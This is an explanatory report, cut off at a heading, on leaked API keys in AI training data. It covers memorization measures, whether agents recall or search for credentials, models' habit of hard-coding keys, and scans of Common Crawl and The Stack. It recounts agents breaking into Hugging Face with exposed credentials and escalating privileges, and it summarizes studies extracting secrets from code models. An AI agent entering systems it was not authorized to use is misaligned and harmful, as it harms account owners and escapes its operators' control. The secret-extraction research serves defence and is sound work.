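# Leaked credentials in AI training data and their use in autonomous intrusions

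## Credentials, training data and memorization

Developers train language models mostly on text from the public web and public code. Some of that text contains passwords and keys that people published by mistake, and some of these still work. A model that has memorized one might reproduce it later. This is more worrying for agents, which are language models that use tools such as a browser or a command line over many steps, because an agent could use a memorized credential to enter a system without permission. How likely this is depends on how often working credentials reach training data, how well models memorize them, and whether an agent would need a memorized one when it can look for others as it works.

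### Passwords, keys and tokens

A credential, or secret, is a string that grants access to a system. The most familiar kind is the password, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines as a string of characters used to authenticate an identity or verify that someone is allowed access. People usually choose their own passwords and try to remember them.

Programs use other credentials, such as API keys. An API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests that an online service accepts from other programs, and an API key is a long, usually random string that identifies a program or account to the service. An online shop, for instance, sends a key to its payment processor with each charge. An access token is similar but often carries a particular user's permission, so an application can act for that user. Microsoft's *Examine code secrets*, a training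 page for developers, also lists private encryption keys and database connection strings, which can hold a server's address, a username and a password in one line.

Anyone with a valid credential can get in without defeating any security measure, and the owner may not notice an attacker because the access looks legitimate. The only remedy is revocation, which means cancelling the credential so that the service no longer accepts it. A credential that the service still accepts is called live.

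Most leaks start when developers, for convenience, write a key directly into source code or a configuration file and then publish the file. Deleting the key afterwards does little because, as Microsoft explains, it stays in the project's history of changes, in copies that other developers have made, and in caches and archives. SecurityWeek reports that GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, found about 39 million leaked secrets on its platform in one year. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* cites a survey in which 30.3% of developers had come across a leak.

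Web pages also leak keys through their JavaScript. Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, examined about ten million websites as a browser loads them. Before a site goes live, build tools merge its source files and settings into compiled JavaScript bundles, which every visitor's browser downloads. A key that the developers meant to keep on the server can end up in a bundle. Of the exposures in JavaScript, 62% appeared only in such bundles, and another 16% came from third-party scripts. The keys had been exposed for 12 months on average.

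People also paste credentials into public text. *Secret Leak Detection in Software Issue Reports using LLMs* (2024) describes how developers include logs, error messages and shell commands in bug reports, and these sometimes contain a working key. Credentials also leak through online code-formatting tools, some of which save what users paste. The security firm WatchTowr collected roughly 80,000 saved files from such tools and found thousands of secrets in them, according to SecurityWeek.

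### From public text to model weights

A pretraining corpus is the web text and code from which a language model first learns. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) describe in unusual detail how they assembled one. They started with a version of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, that other researchers had filtered with a model to keep the pages better suited to training and had cleared of duplicates. They then split the text into tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and joined randomly ordered documents into long training sequences. The resulting corpus had more than 500 billion tokens, compared with the 15 trillion used to train Meta's Llama 3.

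The code in training data comes largely from public repositories, and Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) note in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* that model developers increasingly draw on users' coding sessions as well. Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2023) observed in *The (ab)use of Open Source Code to Train Large Language Models* that training code was commonly unsanitized, and that text its owner later deletes from the web remains in any model that has already learned from it. Training data from a crawl that saves only a server's first response will lack many of the keys that Demir and colleagues found, because those keys load afterwards.

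A language model is trained to predict the next token. At each position, it assigns a probability p to the token that actually comes next and incurs a loss of −log₂ p bits. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, to lower the total loss. On ordinary prose, the model can lower its loss considerably by learning grammar, facts and common phrasing. The characters of a random key follow no such patterns. Once the model has learned that the key consists of letters and digits, the best it can do without storing the key is to assign equal probability to the 62 possible characters, which gives a loss of about 5.95 bits per character. It can lower the loss further only by storing the actual characters.

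In *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs*, Speicher, Khan and colleagues (2024) studied memorization by training models of up to 13 billion parameters (the number of weights, the usual measure of model size) on random strings, up to 100 times per string. Accuracy first rose to the level of a random guess and stayed there, because the models had learned which characters occur but not where. A 1-billion-parameter model reached this plateau after about eight passes. Accuracy then climbed towards 100% as the models memorized the string. They memorized its tokens in no particular order, so a model can memorize parts of a key without memorizing all of it. Strings drawn from a larger alphabet were harder to guess but quicker to memorize, and longer strings took more exposures. Real pretraining is much less favourable to memorization, since a leaked key may occur a handful of times among trillions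 of tokens.

### What counts as memorization

*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorization from extraction, which are often confused. Memorization means that a model's weights hold a piece of training text in some form, and extraction means that the model reproduces that text in its output. Extraction requires memorization, but a model can memorize a string that no known prompt makes it reproduce.

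Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) turned this into a test in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. A string s is extractable with k tokens of context if the training data contains a k-token passage p immediately followed by s, and the model, given p, outputs s when it picks the most probable token at every step. A common version, described in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), takes 100 tokens of training text, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it produces the other 50.

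Looser definitions allow false positives. *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) counts a string as memorized if it occurs in the training data and any prompt makes the model output it. Read literally, this includes a training string that the model outputs only because the prompt contains it and asks the model to repeat it. The paper's main experiment avoided this problem by giving the model only a start-of-text marker. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts that ask for repetition on 3,000 passages from a model's training data and 3,000 that the model had never seen. The model copied both sets equally well, so copying a passage from the prompt was not evidence that the model had memorized it.

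To correct for this, they compare the probability the model assigns to a candidate passage with the probabilities it assigns to N similar passages that cannot have been in its training data. They count how many of the N passages score at least as high as the candidate, add one, and divide by N + 1. If the result is no larger than a false-positive rate fixed in advance, such as 1%, they conclude that the model has memorized the candidate. A larger result is inconclusive, because the model may have memorized the text even if the chosen prompt does not elicit it. Meeus and colleagues use a related test with two models, only one of which was trained on the passage. They count the passage as memorized only if that model reproduces it and the other does not.

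Comparing a model's results on training passages with its results on unseen ones matters most for short texts. When Cooper and colleagues asked a model for the last 10 tokens of Wikipedia passages, it completed unseen passages about 24% as often as training passages, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions were good guesses. For prose, Cooper and colleagues give the accepted minimum length as 50 tokens, or about 37 words.

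### Why a random key is a good test

An API key is much shorter than 37 words, yet it makes better evidence. The reason is entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable a string is. If a service draws each of n characters at random from an alphabet of a symbols, the key carries n × log₂ a bits. For 32 characters drawn from the 26 capital letters, 26 small letters and 10 digits:

32 × log₂ 62 ≈ 32 × 5.954 ≈ 190.5 bits

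That is one of about 2.3 × 10⁵⁷ possibilities. A billion guesses a second since the beginning of the universe would have covered about 4 × 10²⁶ of them.

Real tokens come close to this. GitHub said in 2021 that its redesigned access tokens contain 30 random characters from the same alphabet, which gives them 178 bits of entropy, up from 160 in the previous format. It also reported creating at least 18,000 personal access tokens on its busiest days. At 18,000 a day, it would issue about 66 million in ten years, and a random guess would still have only about a 10⁻⁴⁶ chance of matching one of them. Chance therefore cannot explain a model outputting a complete key that was in its training data but not in the prompt.

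NIST's *Strength of Passwords* notes that the entropy of passwords people choose is hard to estimate because people are predictable. For example, a user who wanted "password" but has to add a capital letter and a digit is quite likely to pick "Password1". Singling out any one of the million most common passwords takes at most 20 bits. If a model produces one of them, the output alone cannot show whether the model memorized it from a leaked file or learned what passwords tend to look like.

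Only the random part of a key counts in this calculation. Many services begin their keys with fixed characters that identify the issuer, and a model can learn those as easily as any common word.

### What makes a string stick

Repetition has the clearest effect on memorization. Carlini and colleagues tested models of 125 million to 6 billion parameters on text from their own training data and found that the share they could extract rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies. They could extract only a small share of the strings that had just a few copies. Larger models also memorized more. On a sample weighted towards repeated text, a tenfold larger model reproduced 19 percentage points more. To check whether larger models were just better at guessing, the researchers gave the same prompts to a model of similar size trained on different data. It completed about 6% of the passages,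 compared with 40% for the model trained on them.

These were observations of finished models, so they leave open whether something else about repeated text makes it easy to store. To test this under controlled conditions, Wei and colleagues inserted chosen passages into a corpus between 0 and 256 times at random, and trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. Memorization depended on how frequent a passage was relative to the whole corpus, so a password that appears once in a small corpus is memorized better than the same password in a large one. The bigger model needed fewer copies. Passages that appeared only in the first quarter of training were no longer retained in the finished model, while passages in the last quarter were easier to extract than usual. Today's leading models are far larger and train on far more text. Those two differences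 have opposite effects on memorization, so the experiment does not show how well one of these models would memorize a single leaked key.

Whether a model reproduces a memorized string also depends on the text it is prompted with. Carlini and colleagues could extract 33% of their test sequences from the largest model with 50 tokens of preceding text, and 65% with 450. For a credential, the useful context is text that appeared only next to it, such as an account name or an unusual comment, because a standard line of code that precedes thousands of different keys does little to identify a particular one.

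Wei and colleagues found the same thing with invented biographies. When the prompt contained most of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model could identify the missing details with nearly 100% accuracy after training on 16 copies. Accuracy was much lower when the prompt contained only the name. Each biography included a long random identifier, the detail most like an API key. The software registry npm used such identifiers as access tokens until 2021, according to GitHub's *announcing npms new access token format*. The models memorized some kinds of detail, including these identifiers, differently from others. They could also memorize one fact from a document but not another, so a model may have memorized the name of an account's owner but not the account's key.

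### Recall, run-time search and invention

When a credential appears in a model's output, the model may have produced it from its weights alone (recall), found it on the web or in a file while carrying out a task (run-time search), or made up a string in the right format that no service ever issued. *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization* (2024) treats such invented credentials as a regular product of code models, which anyone studying memorization has to separate from the real ones.

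Researchers can rule out search by taking away the model's tools and keeping the string out of the prompt. A match with the training data rules out invention, given the odds above. The format alone can also reveal some invented credentials. The last six characters of a GitHub token are a 32-bit checksum computed from the rest of the token, and a string of random characters would pass that check about once in 57 billion tries. None of these checks shows that a credential still works, because a model can recall a key perfectly years after its owner revoked it.

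### What an agent adds

A model that only writes text can at worst print a credential, and a person then has to decide what to do with it. An agent works in a loop. It issues a command or request, reads the result, and uses it to choose the next step. Work by Meeus and colleagues gives an idea of how much the loop contributes. They needed to run thousands of code fragments that depended on missing files and outside services. Coding agents, which could read an error and try again, reached a usable result for about 90% of the fragments, compared with 12.8% without agents.

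The loop lets an agent try a string as a credential and learn from the service's reply whether it works, so even unreliable recall could be useful. It also exposes the agent to many more credentials than its training data supplied. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) contrasts an ordinary application, which keeps a secret within a few trusted processes, with an agent, whose stored conversations, retrieved documents, tool descriptions and execution logs can each hold a copy of anything it has read. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) describes a common way this happens, in which a program the agent runs prints a key to the screen and the key becomes part of the text the agent works from. If the agent later logs in with that key, the login is valid, and nothing in it shows whether the key came from the model's weights or from a file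 the agent had just opened.

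## Three views of the danger

Some researchers argue that the leaked credentials a model memorizes in training are dangerous in themselves, because anyone who can get the model to output one may be able to use it. Reports of actual intrusions suggest that agents have little need for memorized credentials, since they can search for others. Truffle Security, a security vendor, worries most about hard-coding, the practice of writing a key directly into source code. It argues that models pick up the practice from their training data and pass it on to developers, who then leak new keys. These views could all be true, but they differ on where most of the harm lies and therefore on what to fix.

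### Memorized keys as a risk in themselves

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Your Code Secret Belongs to Me*, made the argument about code completion tools, which suggest code as a programmer types. They cite a count of more than 100,000 GitHub repositories where developers had published credentials by mistake, with thousands of new secrets appearing each day. Completion tools learn from public code, so they have probably memorized some of these secrets and will output them given the right prompt. An attacker needs only the suggestions that every user sees, not the model's weights or training data. If a key obtained this way still works, the attacker can enter the service it belongs to, steal data, send messages from the owner's account or run up large bills.

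The evidence is strongest for the middle of this argument. All six tools that Huang and colleagues tested produced some secrets that also appeared in public code. Sometimes the secret was different from the one originally in the file they used as a prompt, so an attacker does not always need the exact text that surrounded a key. The evidence for the last step is much weaker. For ethical reasons, the researchers checked only keys for the practice versions of payment services. Two worked, but both were sample keys from a payment company's documentation, and the researchers considered them harmless.

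Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Secrets Extraction Against Black-Box LLMs*, apply the argument to the models behind today's coding agents. They obtained keys from three deployed models and call memorized secrets "an operational security risk". They point out that the harm falls on the key's owner and the service that issued it, as well as on the company that trained the model. They add that service providers may collect users' code, prompts and records of agents' work, and later train on them. They cite one user's complaint that a coding tool had uploaded entire project histories without clear consent. Such histories can still contain deleted credentials.

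This premise about private data matters because an attacker could get a key that was never public from a model but not from a search engine. So far there is no good evidence for it. Zhao and colleagues confirmed that their keys were real by finding each one in public code on GitHub, so all of those keys were available without the model. Their check would also have missed any private key, since a key with no public match looks like one the model invented. They did not test whether the keys still worked, again for ethical reasons.

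In both papers, people set out to extract keys, collected many candidates and then separated the real keys from the invented ones. For memorization to contribute to an autonomous intrusion, an agent would have to do something similar by itself while working on another task. Neither study tested this, and neither describes an agent breaking in with a key it recalled.

### Searching instead of remembering

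One view, inferred from incident reports and figures on new leaks, is that an agent with internet access gains little from recalling credentials in its training data. The agent can search for credentials as it works, and those it finds are exact and usually come with text showing what they are for. A recalled key may contain a wrong character, which makes it useless, and it cannot be newer than the model's training data.

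Secrets leak so quickly that a model's training data soon misses many of them. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), a report by a vendor of secret-scanning software, counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits (saved sets of changes to code) during 2025. At that rate, a model whose training data ended six months ago could not have memorized the about 14 million secrets leaked since then, although many of those would not work.

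Search may also turn up most of the older keys that a model could recall, because the model learned them from public pages. Zhao and colleagues used search to confirm the keys they recovered, so an agent could in principle have found every one of those keys by searching.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, using credentials that OpenAI says they had found exposed on the internet. *Every credential was a read* (2026), by the identity-security vendor Delinea, concludes that once inside, the agents gained each new privilege by reading a credential stored in a system they had already entered. Delinea has a commercial interest in describing intrusions as credential problems, and the agents also exploited software flaws. But if Delinea is right about the credentials, a model's memory of public text would have been little help at this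 stage, because a company's internal keys rarely appear there. Such keys are also plentiful. GitGuardian estimates that internal code repositories are about six times as likely as public ones to contain hard-coded secrets.

This reasoning has some gaps. When GitGuardian retested credentials that had been valid in 2022, more than 64% were still valid in January 2026, so a key that a model recalls from training data may still work even if it is a few years old. Some owners delete a leaked key from the web but never revoke it, so a model might recall a working key that a search no longer finds. An agent might also be able to reach a login page but not the wider web, which would leave it with only its memory and whatever files it can read. Incident reports provide little evidence of how much recall would help in these situations, because an agent that can search has little reason to rely on memory.

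### Learned habit

Truffle Security argues that hard-coded credentials in training data teach models to hard-code them, even if the models never reproduce a real key. *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) presents this argument alongside a scan of Common Crawl that found about 12,000 live credentials. Leon points out that a model in training cannot tell a valid key from an invalid one, so revoked keys and made-up examples teach it to hard-code just as effectively as live keys do.

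This is plausible given what is known about how models learn. Memorizing a random key helps a model predict only that key, while learning the habit of putting a key in quotation marks next to the name of a service helps it predict a huge number of files a little better. One would therefore expect models to learn the habit much more readily than they memorize individual keys.

The rest of the argument concerns what people do with the model's code. A developer asks for a program that uses an online service, and the model writes one with a place for the key in the source code. The developer pastes in a real key and publishes the file. Leon thinks this is most likely among people with little coding experience, who may not know the danger. The published file can then become training data for later models, which would reinforce the habit of putting keys in source code.

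Pawel Bulowski, who directs generative AI at the automotive software company Aptiv, made much the same argument to The Stack, a technology news site, saying that models trained on exposed keys come to treat the practice as normal and repeat it. Martin Greenfield, chief executive of the security vendor Quod Orbis, told the same site that responsibility "falls squarely on developers", who could prevent most of the problem by replacing their keys regularly and following better development practices. The two positions are compatible, since a model can give bad advice that a careful developer would reject, but they lead to different remedies.

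### Do models recommend hard-coding?

Truffle Security had tested this a few months before its scan. In *LLMs are Teaching Developers to Hardcode API Keys*, Leon (2024) gave popular models two ordinary Python programming tasks, sending a message through the workplace chat service Slack and making a one-dollar charge through the payment company Stripe. (The number of models is ten in the article's summary but nine in its main text.) Leon left the models' settings unchanged and tested the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models through those companies' own chat products.

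Slack and Stripe were chosen because their documentation handled keys differently. Slack's documentation told developers to keep the key in an environment variable, a setting the program reads from the machine it runs on, so that the key stays out of the code. Stripe's documentation showed the key in the code itself. A model that followed each company's documentation would therefore have hard-coded only the Stripe key.

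Most of the models produced insecure code, and hard-coding the key was the more common answer even where the documentation advised against it. This suggests a general tendency, though two tasks are thin evidence. The newest and most capable models did best. Neither task supplied a key, so a model could write only a placeholder or an invented key. Whether the code led to a leak would depend on what a developer did next.

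Leon then gave the same tasks to GPT-4o inside a popular code editor. The model used environment variables when asked to edit a file, but hard-coded the credentials when asked in the editor's chat window. In both cases, the hidden instructions that the editor sent with the request did not mention security. A filter in the chat window recognized the hard-coded credential as a vulnerability, but the editor only added a small notice, which Leon overlooked the first ten or so times.

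I would be wrong to read this as a fixed property of the model, since the same weights gave both answers.

Leon accepts this, and lists later training, safety measures and the wording of the request as influences alongside the original training data. Leon thinks the most hopeful remedy in the short term is coding tools that filter out insecure code before the developer sees it.

Later work suggests that models continued to hard-code credentials after 2024. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) lists hard-coded credentials among the most common weaknesses in model-written code, at 27.8% for the Java samples. They often appeared where a program connects to a database. One of the models was GPT-4.1, which is now well behind the best available, so the figure may be too high for current models.

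It is harder to show that the habit causes more leaks. GitGuardian found that commits made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaked secrets at a rate of 3.2%, compared with 1.5% for all public commits. The company warns against treating the gap as a simple failure of the tool, because developers decide what to accept and publish, and can override a warning. People who use coding agents may also differ from other developers, or build more programs that need keys.

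GitGuardian's totals fit another, simpler explanation for the growth in leaks, which is that AI increases them mainly by helping people write more code. New secrets rose by 34% in 2025, but public commits rose by 43%, so the number of secrets per commit fell by about 6%. If models were widely spreading the habit of putting secrets in code, that number would probably have risen, although AI-assisted commits may have been too small a share of the total to affect it much.

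Documentation can also spread the habit, even when no model is involved. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets, 2,117 of them valid, in public configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside tools. Popular setup guides for the protocol often told developers to put keys directly into those files.

### Where the views part

Memorized keys are a serious danger only if training corpora contain live ones, and the danger is greater if some of those were never public. Models can learn the habit of hard-coding keys from many examples of it, whether or not the keys work. Masking every key before training would prevent models from memorizing them, but they might still learn to hard-code keys, because the training data would still contain code with a place for a key in it.

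Those who worry about memorization need to show that models output complete, real keys and that an attacker or agent can tell them from invented ones. Truffle Security's argument depends more on whether current models still hard-code keys when nobody has mentioned security. A model could do that constantly without ever reproducing a real key.

Even a perfectly recalled key may no longer work or may open nothing of value, and the agent may not be able to identify the account it belongs to. If the agent could have found the same key with a quick search, the model's memory adds almost nothing to the danger. The keys that matter most to this dispute are the ones that still work and that a search would miss.

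Finally, the views differ on how to interpret actual intrusions by agents. One well-documented break-in with a key that a model recalled from its training data would show that recall can matter in practice. Break-ins with keys that agents found elsewhere would show only that searching is often enough, no matter how many there were. To connect an intrusion to learned habit, investigators would have to establish that a model had written the code that exposed the key.

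## How many working credentials public training data contains

The best-known count of live credentials in public training data comes from Truffle Security's scan of Common Crawl, in which Leon found 11,908 in one month's archive. Scans of public code have since found far more. No outsider has scanned the training data of the leading commercial models, whose developers keep it private.

### The Common Crawl scan

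Leon used Truffle Security's own scanner, TruffleHog, which searches for strings in the formats that particular services use, then tries each one with the matching service. Leon counted only credentials that the service accepted. Keys for the email marketing service Mailchimp were the most common, with nearly 1,500 written into the HTML and JavaScript of web pages.

Leon describes the archive as 400 terabytes of compressed data from 2.67 billion pages. Common Crawl's *December 2024 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2024) gives slightly different figures, 2.64 billion pages and 394 tebibytes (about 433 terabytes), and makes clear that this is the size before compression. Compressed, the archive takes up about 81 tebibytes. Neither discrepancy changes the picture much. On Leon's page count, the density of distinct live credentials is:

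2.67 billion pages ÷ 11,908 credentials ≈ 224,000 pages per credential

Live credentials appeared on 2.76 million pages, or about one page in 970. These pages far outnumber the credentials themselves because 63% of the credentials appeared on more than one page. The other 4,400 or so appeared on one page each. A few keys account for many of the copies. A single key for Walk Score, a service that rates how walkable an address is, appeared 57,029 times across 1,871 subdomains.

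A model is most likely to memorize the heavily copied keys, but these may not be the most dangerous. Some services issue keys meant for public web pages, where they do little more than identify the site. Demir and colleagues criticize the scan for not separating these from private keys, which probably makes the exposure look worse than it was. Other copies are mistakes. Leon found software firms that had used one key on many of their clients' sites.

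### Why the archive holds more, and a model may see less

The archive must contain more live credentials than Leon counted, because the scanner can test a string only if it recognizes the format and can identify the service to check it against. The password to a company's own server usually meets neither condition. Leon reports finding far more unverifiable strings that resembled secrets than live credentials. GitGuardian estimates that a company that acted only on secrets it could test would miss 46% of the critical ones.

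Counting every string that looks like a credential would give a worse estimate, though. Demir and colleagues found about 2 million candidates for the 14 services they studied, and only 1,748 of them, or 0.09%, worked. Most of the rest were harmless identifiers, such as session and tracking codes, that happened to fit a loose pattern. For services with more distinctive formats, most of the failures were well-formed keys that no longer worked. Human labellers also rejected most candidates, though a smaller share. For *SecretBench*, Basak, Neil and colleagues (2023) labelled 97,479 candidate strings from 818 GitHub repositories and judged 15,084 of them, or about 15%, to be true secrets.

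It is unknown how many of the 11,908 credentials would reach a model, because Leon scanned the archive before any of the filtering developers do for training. Developers discard most of what Common Crawl collects and remove duplicates, so a key with 57,029 copies in the archive may have only a handful in the finished corpus. They also usually train on a page's readable text without its underlying code, which would remove many keys in scripts and web forms, including Mailchimp keys of the kind Leon found. Common Crawl's text-only version of the archive is about one-eleventh the size of the full version Leon scanned, when both are compressed.

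Training data could also contain more working keys than the 11,908 found in the December crawl. A developer may combine many months of Common Crawl, and each month adds some new keys. But multiplying 11,908 by the number of months would overstate the total, because only 1.05 billion of the December addresses had not appeared in earlier crawls. Developers also use sources other than Common Crawl. A Common Crawl engineer told the Mozilla Foundation (2024) that the archive's share of the web is "very, very small".

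### What the DeepSeek headline shows

Leon's headline places the keys "in DeepSeek's Training Data" because DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trains on Common Crawl, as many developers do. Leon did not examine DeepSeek's data and acknowledges in the article that Truffle Security had no access to proprietary datasets.

The dates make the headline hard to defend. Common Crawl collected these pages between 1 and 15 December 2024 and announced the archive on 18 December. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December, and R1, the model that made the company famous a month later, was built on V3. Pretraining a model of that size takes weeks, so neither could have learned from this archive in pretraining. Earlier archives probably contained many of the same keys, and some very likely reached DeepSeek. The scan cannot establish which ones did, or whether any model memorized them.

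Some of the coverage claimed more than Leon had. SC Media's *12K hardcoded API keys and passwords found in public LLM training data* put the number of affected pages at 2.76 billion, more than the archive contains. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 956* lists ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini among the systems allegedly implicated, although the scan did not test any models.

### Leaks in public code

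Code repositories are a richer source of credentials than web pages, and researchers have studied them for longer. *How Bad Can It Git?* (Meli, McNiece and Reaves, 2019) was the first large study. The researchers monitored new files on GitHub for nearly six months, searched a snapshot of about 13% of its public repositories, and found 201,642 distinct secrets. Huang and colleagues' figures for leaks on GitHub come from this study.

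For ethical reasons, Meli and colleagues did not test whether any of the secrets worked. They inspected a sample of 240 by hand, looking at the surrounding file and project, and estimated that 89% of all the secrets they had found were sensitive. They searched only for private encryption keys and for API keys with distinctive formats, so they regard their total as a lower bound. They left out passwords, which have no distinctive format. *Malicious and Unintentional Disclosure Risks in Large Language Models for Code Generation* (Rabin, McGregor and Judd, 2025) reports that a later study by Feng and colleagues found more than 142,000 passwords in about 64,000 repositories, 12% of those it examined.

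The secrets with the most copies, which models memorize best, are less likely than others to open anything important. In the hand inspection, 92% of Amazon cloud keys that appeared in only one owner's repositories were sensitive, compared with 67% of those that several owners had published. For RSA private keys, a common type of encryption key, the figures were 75% and 38%. The most common 0.1% of RSA keys made up nearly half of all the copies, and the researchers thought these were probably test keys.

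GitGuardian's annual count of new secrets on public GitHub rose from 11 million in 2021 to 14 million in 2022, 18 million in 2023, 21 million in 2024 and 28.65 million in 2025. Some of the increase may be due to the 105 detectors the company added in 2025. It could not tie 44.6% of the 2025 total to a particular service, which makes those secrets difficult to test.

### The Stack and other named datasets

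Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) is the scan most relevant to code models. It covers version 3 of The Stack, a public collection of code for training language models. Hugging Face crawled GitHub for this version until 7 August 2025 and gathered 58.5 billion files from 224.6 million repositories. When Truffle Security tested the credentials in late July 2026, nearly a year later, 543,699 distinct ones still worked. That is about one for every 108,000 files, or every 413 repositories.

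Working credentials were about as common on GitLab, another code-hosting site. The security engineer Luke Marshall found 17,430 of them in 5.6 million public repositories, or one for every 321 repositories, according to Techzine's *Large-scale GitLab scan reveals more than 17,000 leaked secrets*.

GitGuardian's totals for 2021 to 2025 add up to about 93 million secrets, well over a hundred times the number of live credentials in The Stack. The two counts measure different things. GitGuardian examines every new commit and includes secrets that do not work. The Stack keeps only the version of each repository's main branch at the time of the crawl, so it lacks keys that were deleted earlier, even if they remain in the project's history. Truffle Security also excluded every credential that had stopped working by July 2026.

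That last step also complicates Truffle Security's claim that the rate of leaks "keeps climbing". The company found 3.72 live credentials per million files last changed in 2014, 9.54 for 2022 and 11.62 for 2025. But owners have had over a decade to revoke the keys in the 2014 files and only about a year to revoke those from 2025. The density of surviving keys would therefore rise towards the present even if developers had leaked keys at a constant rate. The figures do show that leaks have continued since February 2024, when GitHub began blocking, by default, uploads to public repositories that contain a secret it recognizes. Files last changed after that held 199,843 of the live credentials.

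The count of 543,699 reflects what a model learns from only if the model was trained on The Stack's raw files. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* describes two versions of the collection. The raw version, *stack-v3-full*, is 113.7 terabytes and is for teams that want to apply their own filters. On that version's page, Hugging Face warns that the files may contain credentials and directs anyone who just wants to train a model to the other version, from which it has removed duplicates, low-quality files and personal information. Truffle Security's total matches the raw version, so the filtered one may contain far fewer credentials.

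An independent comparison of older datasets suggests that secrets can be much less common in one version of a dataset than in another. Rabin and colleagues searched the code in two releases of Dolma, the public corpus behind the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models. Each release had about 90 million code snippets in the languages they examined. The later release took its code from a source that had already been filtered for secrets, and 65% fewer of its snippets contained a secret key. The researchers identified keys by pattern matching and did not test whether they worked.

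Truffle Security has also scanned the public datasets on Hugging Face, where much open training data is stored. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) reports 221,303 distinct live credentials in 6,003 datasets. The Stack and copies derived from it held 51,571 of them, and the Dolma family held 28,110. The Dolma figure is probably the closest available to a count for models that people use, because the Allen Institute publishes what it trains on. It is still too high for any one model, because the family includes several releases and a model does not train on all of them.

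Ayrey found that 44% of the credentials appeared in more than one dataset. People who build a new dataset often start from an existing one and copy any keys it contains. A developer who combines several public datasets without removing duplicates across them may therefore end up with more copies of a key than its owner published.

### Who does the counting

Most of the recent counts come from companies that sell secret scanning or related security products, such as Truffle Security and GitGuardian, which benefit when leaks look numerous and urgent. This incentive is less of a concern for counts of live credentials than for counts of detected ones, because testing a key shows whether the service accepts it. The incentive is more apparent in how the companies present their findings, as in the DeepSeek headline.

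Academic counts tend to be smaller, partly because the researchers set narrower limits. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) cites a December 2025 scan by the security vendor Intruder, which found about 42,000 exposed tokens of 334 types in roughly 5 million web applications. Demir and colleagues examined about twice as many sites and reported 1,748 keys, but they counted only working keys for 14 services, although they had seen 557 types of credential in all. Their count is also not fully independent of the vendors, because they used TruffleHog to find and test the keys, after checking how its tests worked.

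### Private code and agent logs

Closed corpora could contain more or fewer live credentials than public ones. A company with the resources to train a leading model can also scan its data, and it may remove nearly everything a scanner recognizes. But it may also have material that no public scan covers, such as its customers' code and their sessions with coding agents.

GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of internal repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones, so private code would add more credentials to training data than public code if nobody cleaned it. The company suggests that developers are less careful when they think outsiders cannot see their work. In GitGuardian's data, 28% of incidents arose entirely in workplace tools such as chat and ticketing systems, and only 4% involved a secret that was in both those tools and code. An agent that reads a company's messages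 as well as its code could therefore collect a second set of credentials in its logs, largely separate from those in the code.

Researchers have published large collections of chatbot conversations, which provide some direct evidence. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) searched one collection of coding conversations for anything that resembled an API key. Of 209 flagged conversations, 111 contained real secrets. Users had supplied the secrets in 84 of these, for a total of 34 different keys, some of which were still in use.

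Ayrey traced the spread of a key that somebody had pasted into a ChatGPT conversation. A public collection of chat logs included the conversation, other people reused the collection, and the key ended up in 1,131 datasets. The same could happen inside a company that trains on its users' sessions, but no outsider could find the key and warn its owner.

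## Whether models reproduce real API keys

Models can reproduce real API keys from their training data. Researchers have shown this with code completion tools, open-weight models and, in a few examples, recent commercial models. But most of the keys models output are invented, and researchers still have no reliable figure for how often the latest commercial models produce a real one.

### Planted secrets and exposure

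The cleanest way to test for memorization is to plant a secret in the training data, because researchers then know exactly what the model could have learned. In *The Secret Sharer* (2019), Carlini, Liu and colleagues added made-up sentences, each containing a random number, to the training text of small language models. They then compared the probability each trained model assigned to the planted number with the probabilities it assigned to other numbers of the same length.

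They call this measure exposure. Let R be the set of all secrets that fit the format, ranked by the probability that the trained model assigns to each. The exposure of the planted secret s is:

exposure(s) = log₂ |R| − log₂ rank(s)

Here |R| is the number of possible secrets and rank(s) is the position of s in the ranking. There are a billion possible nine-digit numbers, and log₂ of a billion is about 29.9. If the planted number ranks first, its exposure is about 30 bits, the highest possible score, because log₂ 1 is zero. If it ranks thousandth, its exposure is 29.9 − 10.0, or about 20 bits.

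The score also shows how likely the result would be by chance. A model that has not memorized a random number is equally likely to rank it anywhere, so the chance of it coming first is one in a billion. In general, a secret the model has not memorized has a probability of about 2⁻ˣ of scoring x bits or more. Exposure can therefore detect memorization that ordinary prompting would miss. A number ranked thousandth might never appear in the model's output, but a number the model had not memorized would have only a one-in-a-million chance of ranking that high.

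Exposure is harder to use on API keys. The tester has to know the secret and see the model's probabilities, which many commercial services hide. A key also has far too many possible alternatives to rank. Comparing it with a million random strings can directly demonstrate at most about 20 bits of exposure, of the roughly 190 in a 32-character key, and higher figures require extrapolation. Most later studies of keys have instead counted the keys that models output.

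### Code completion tools

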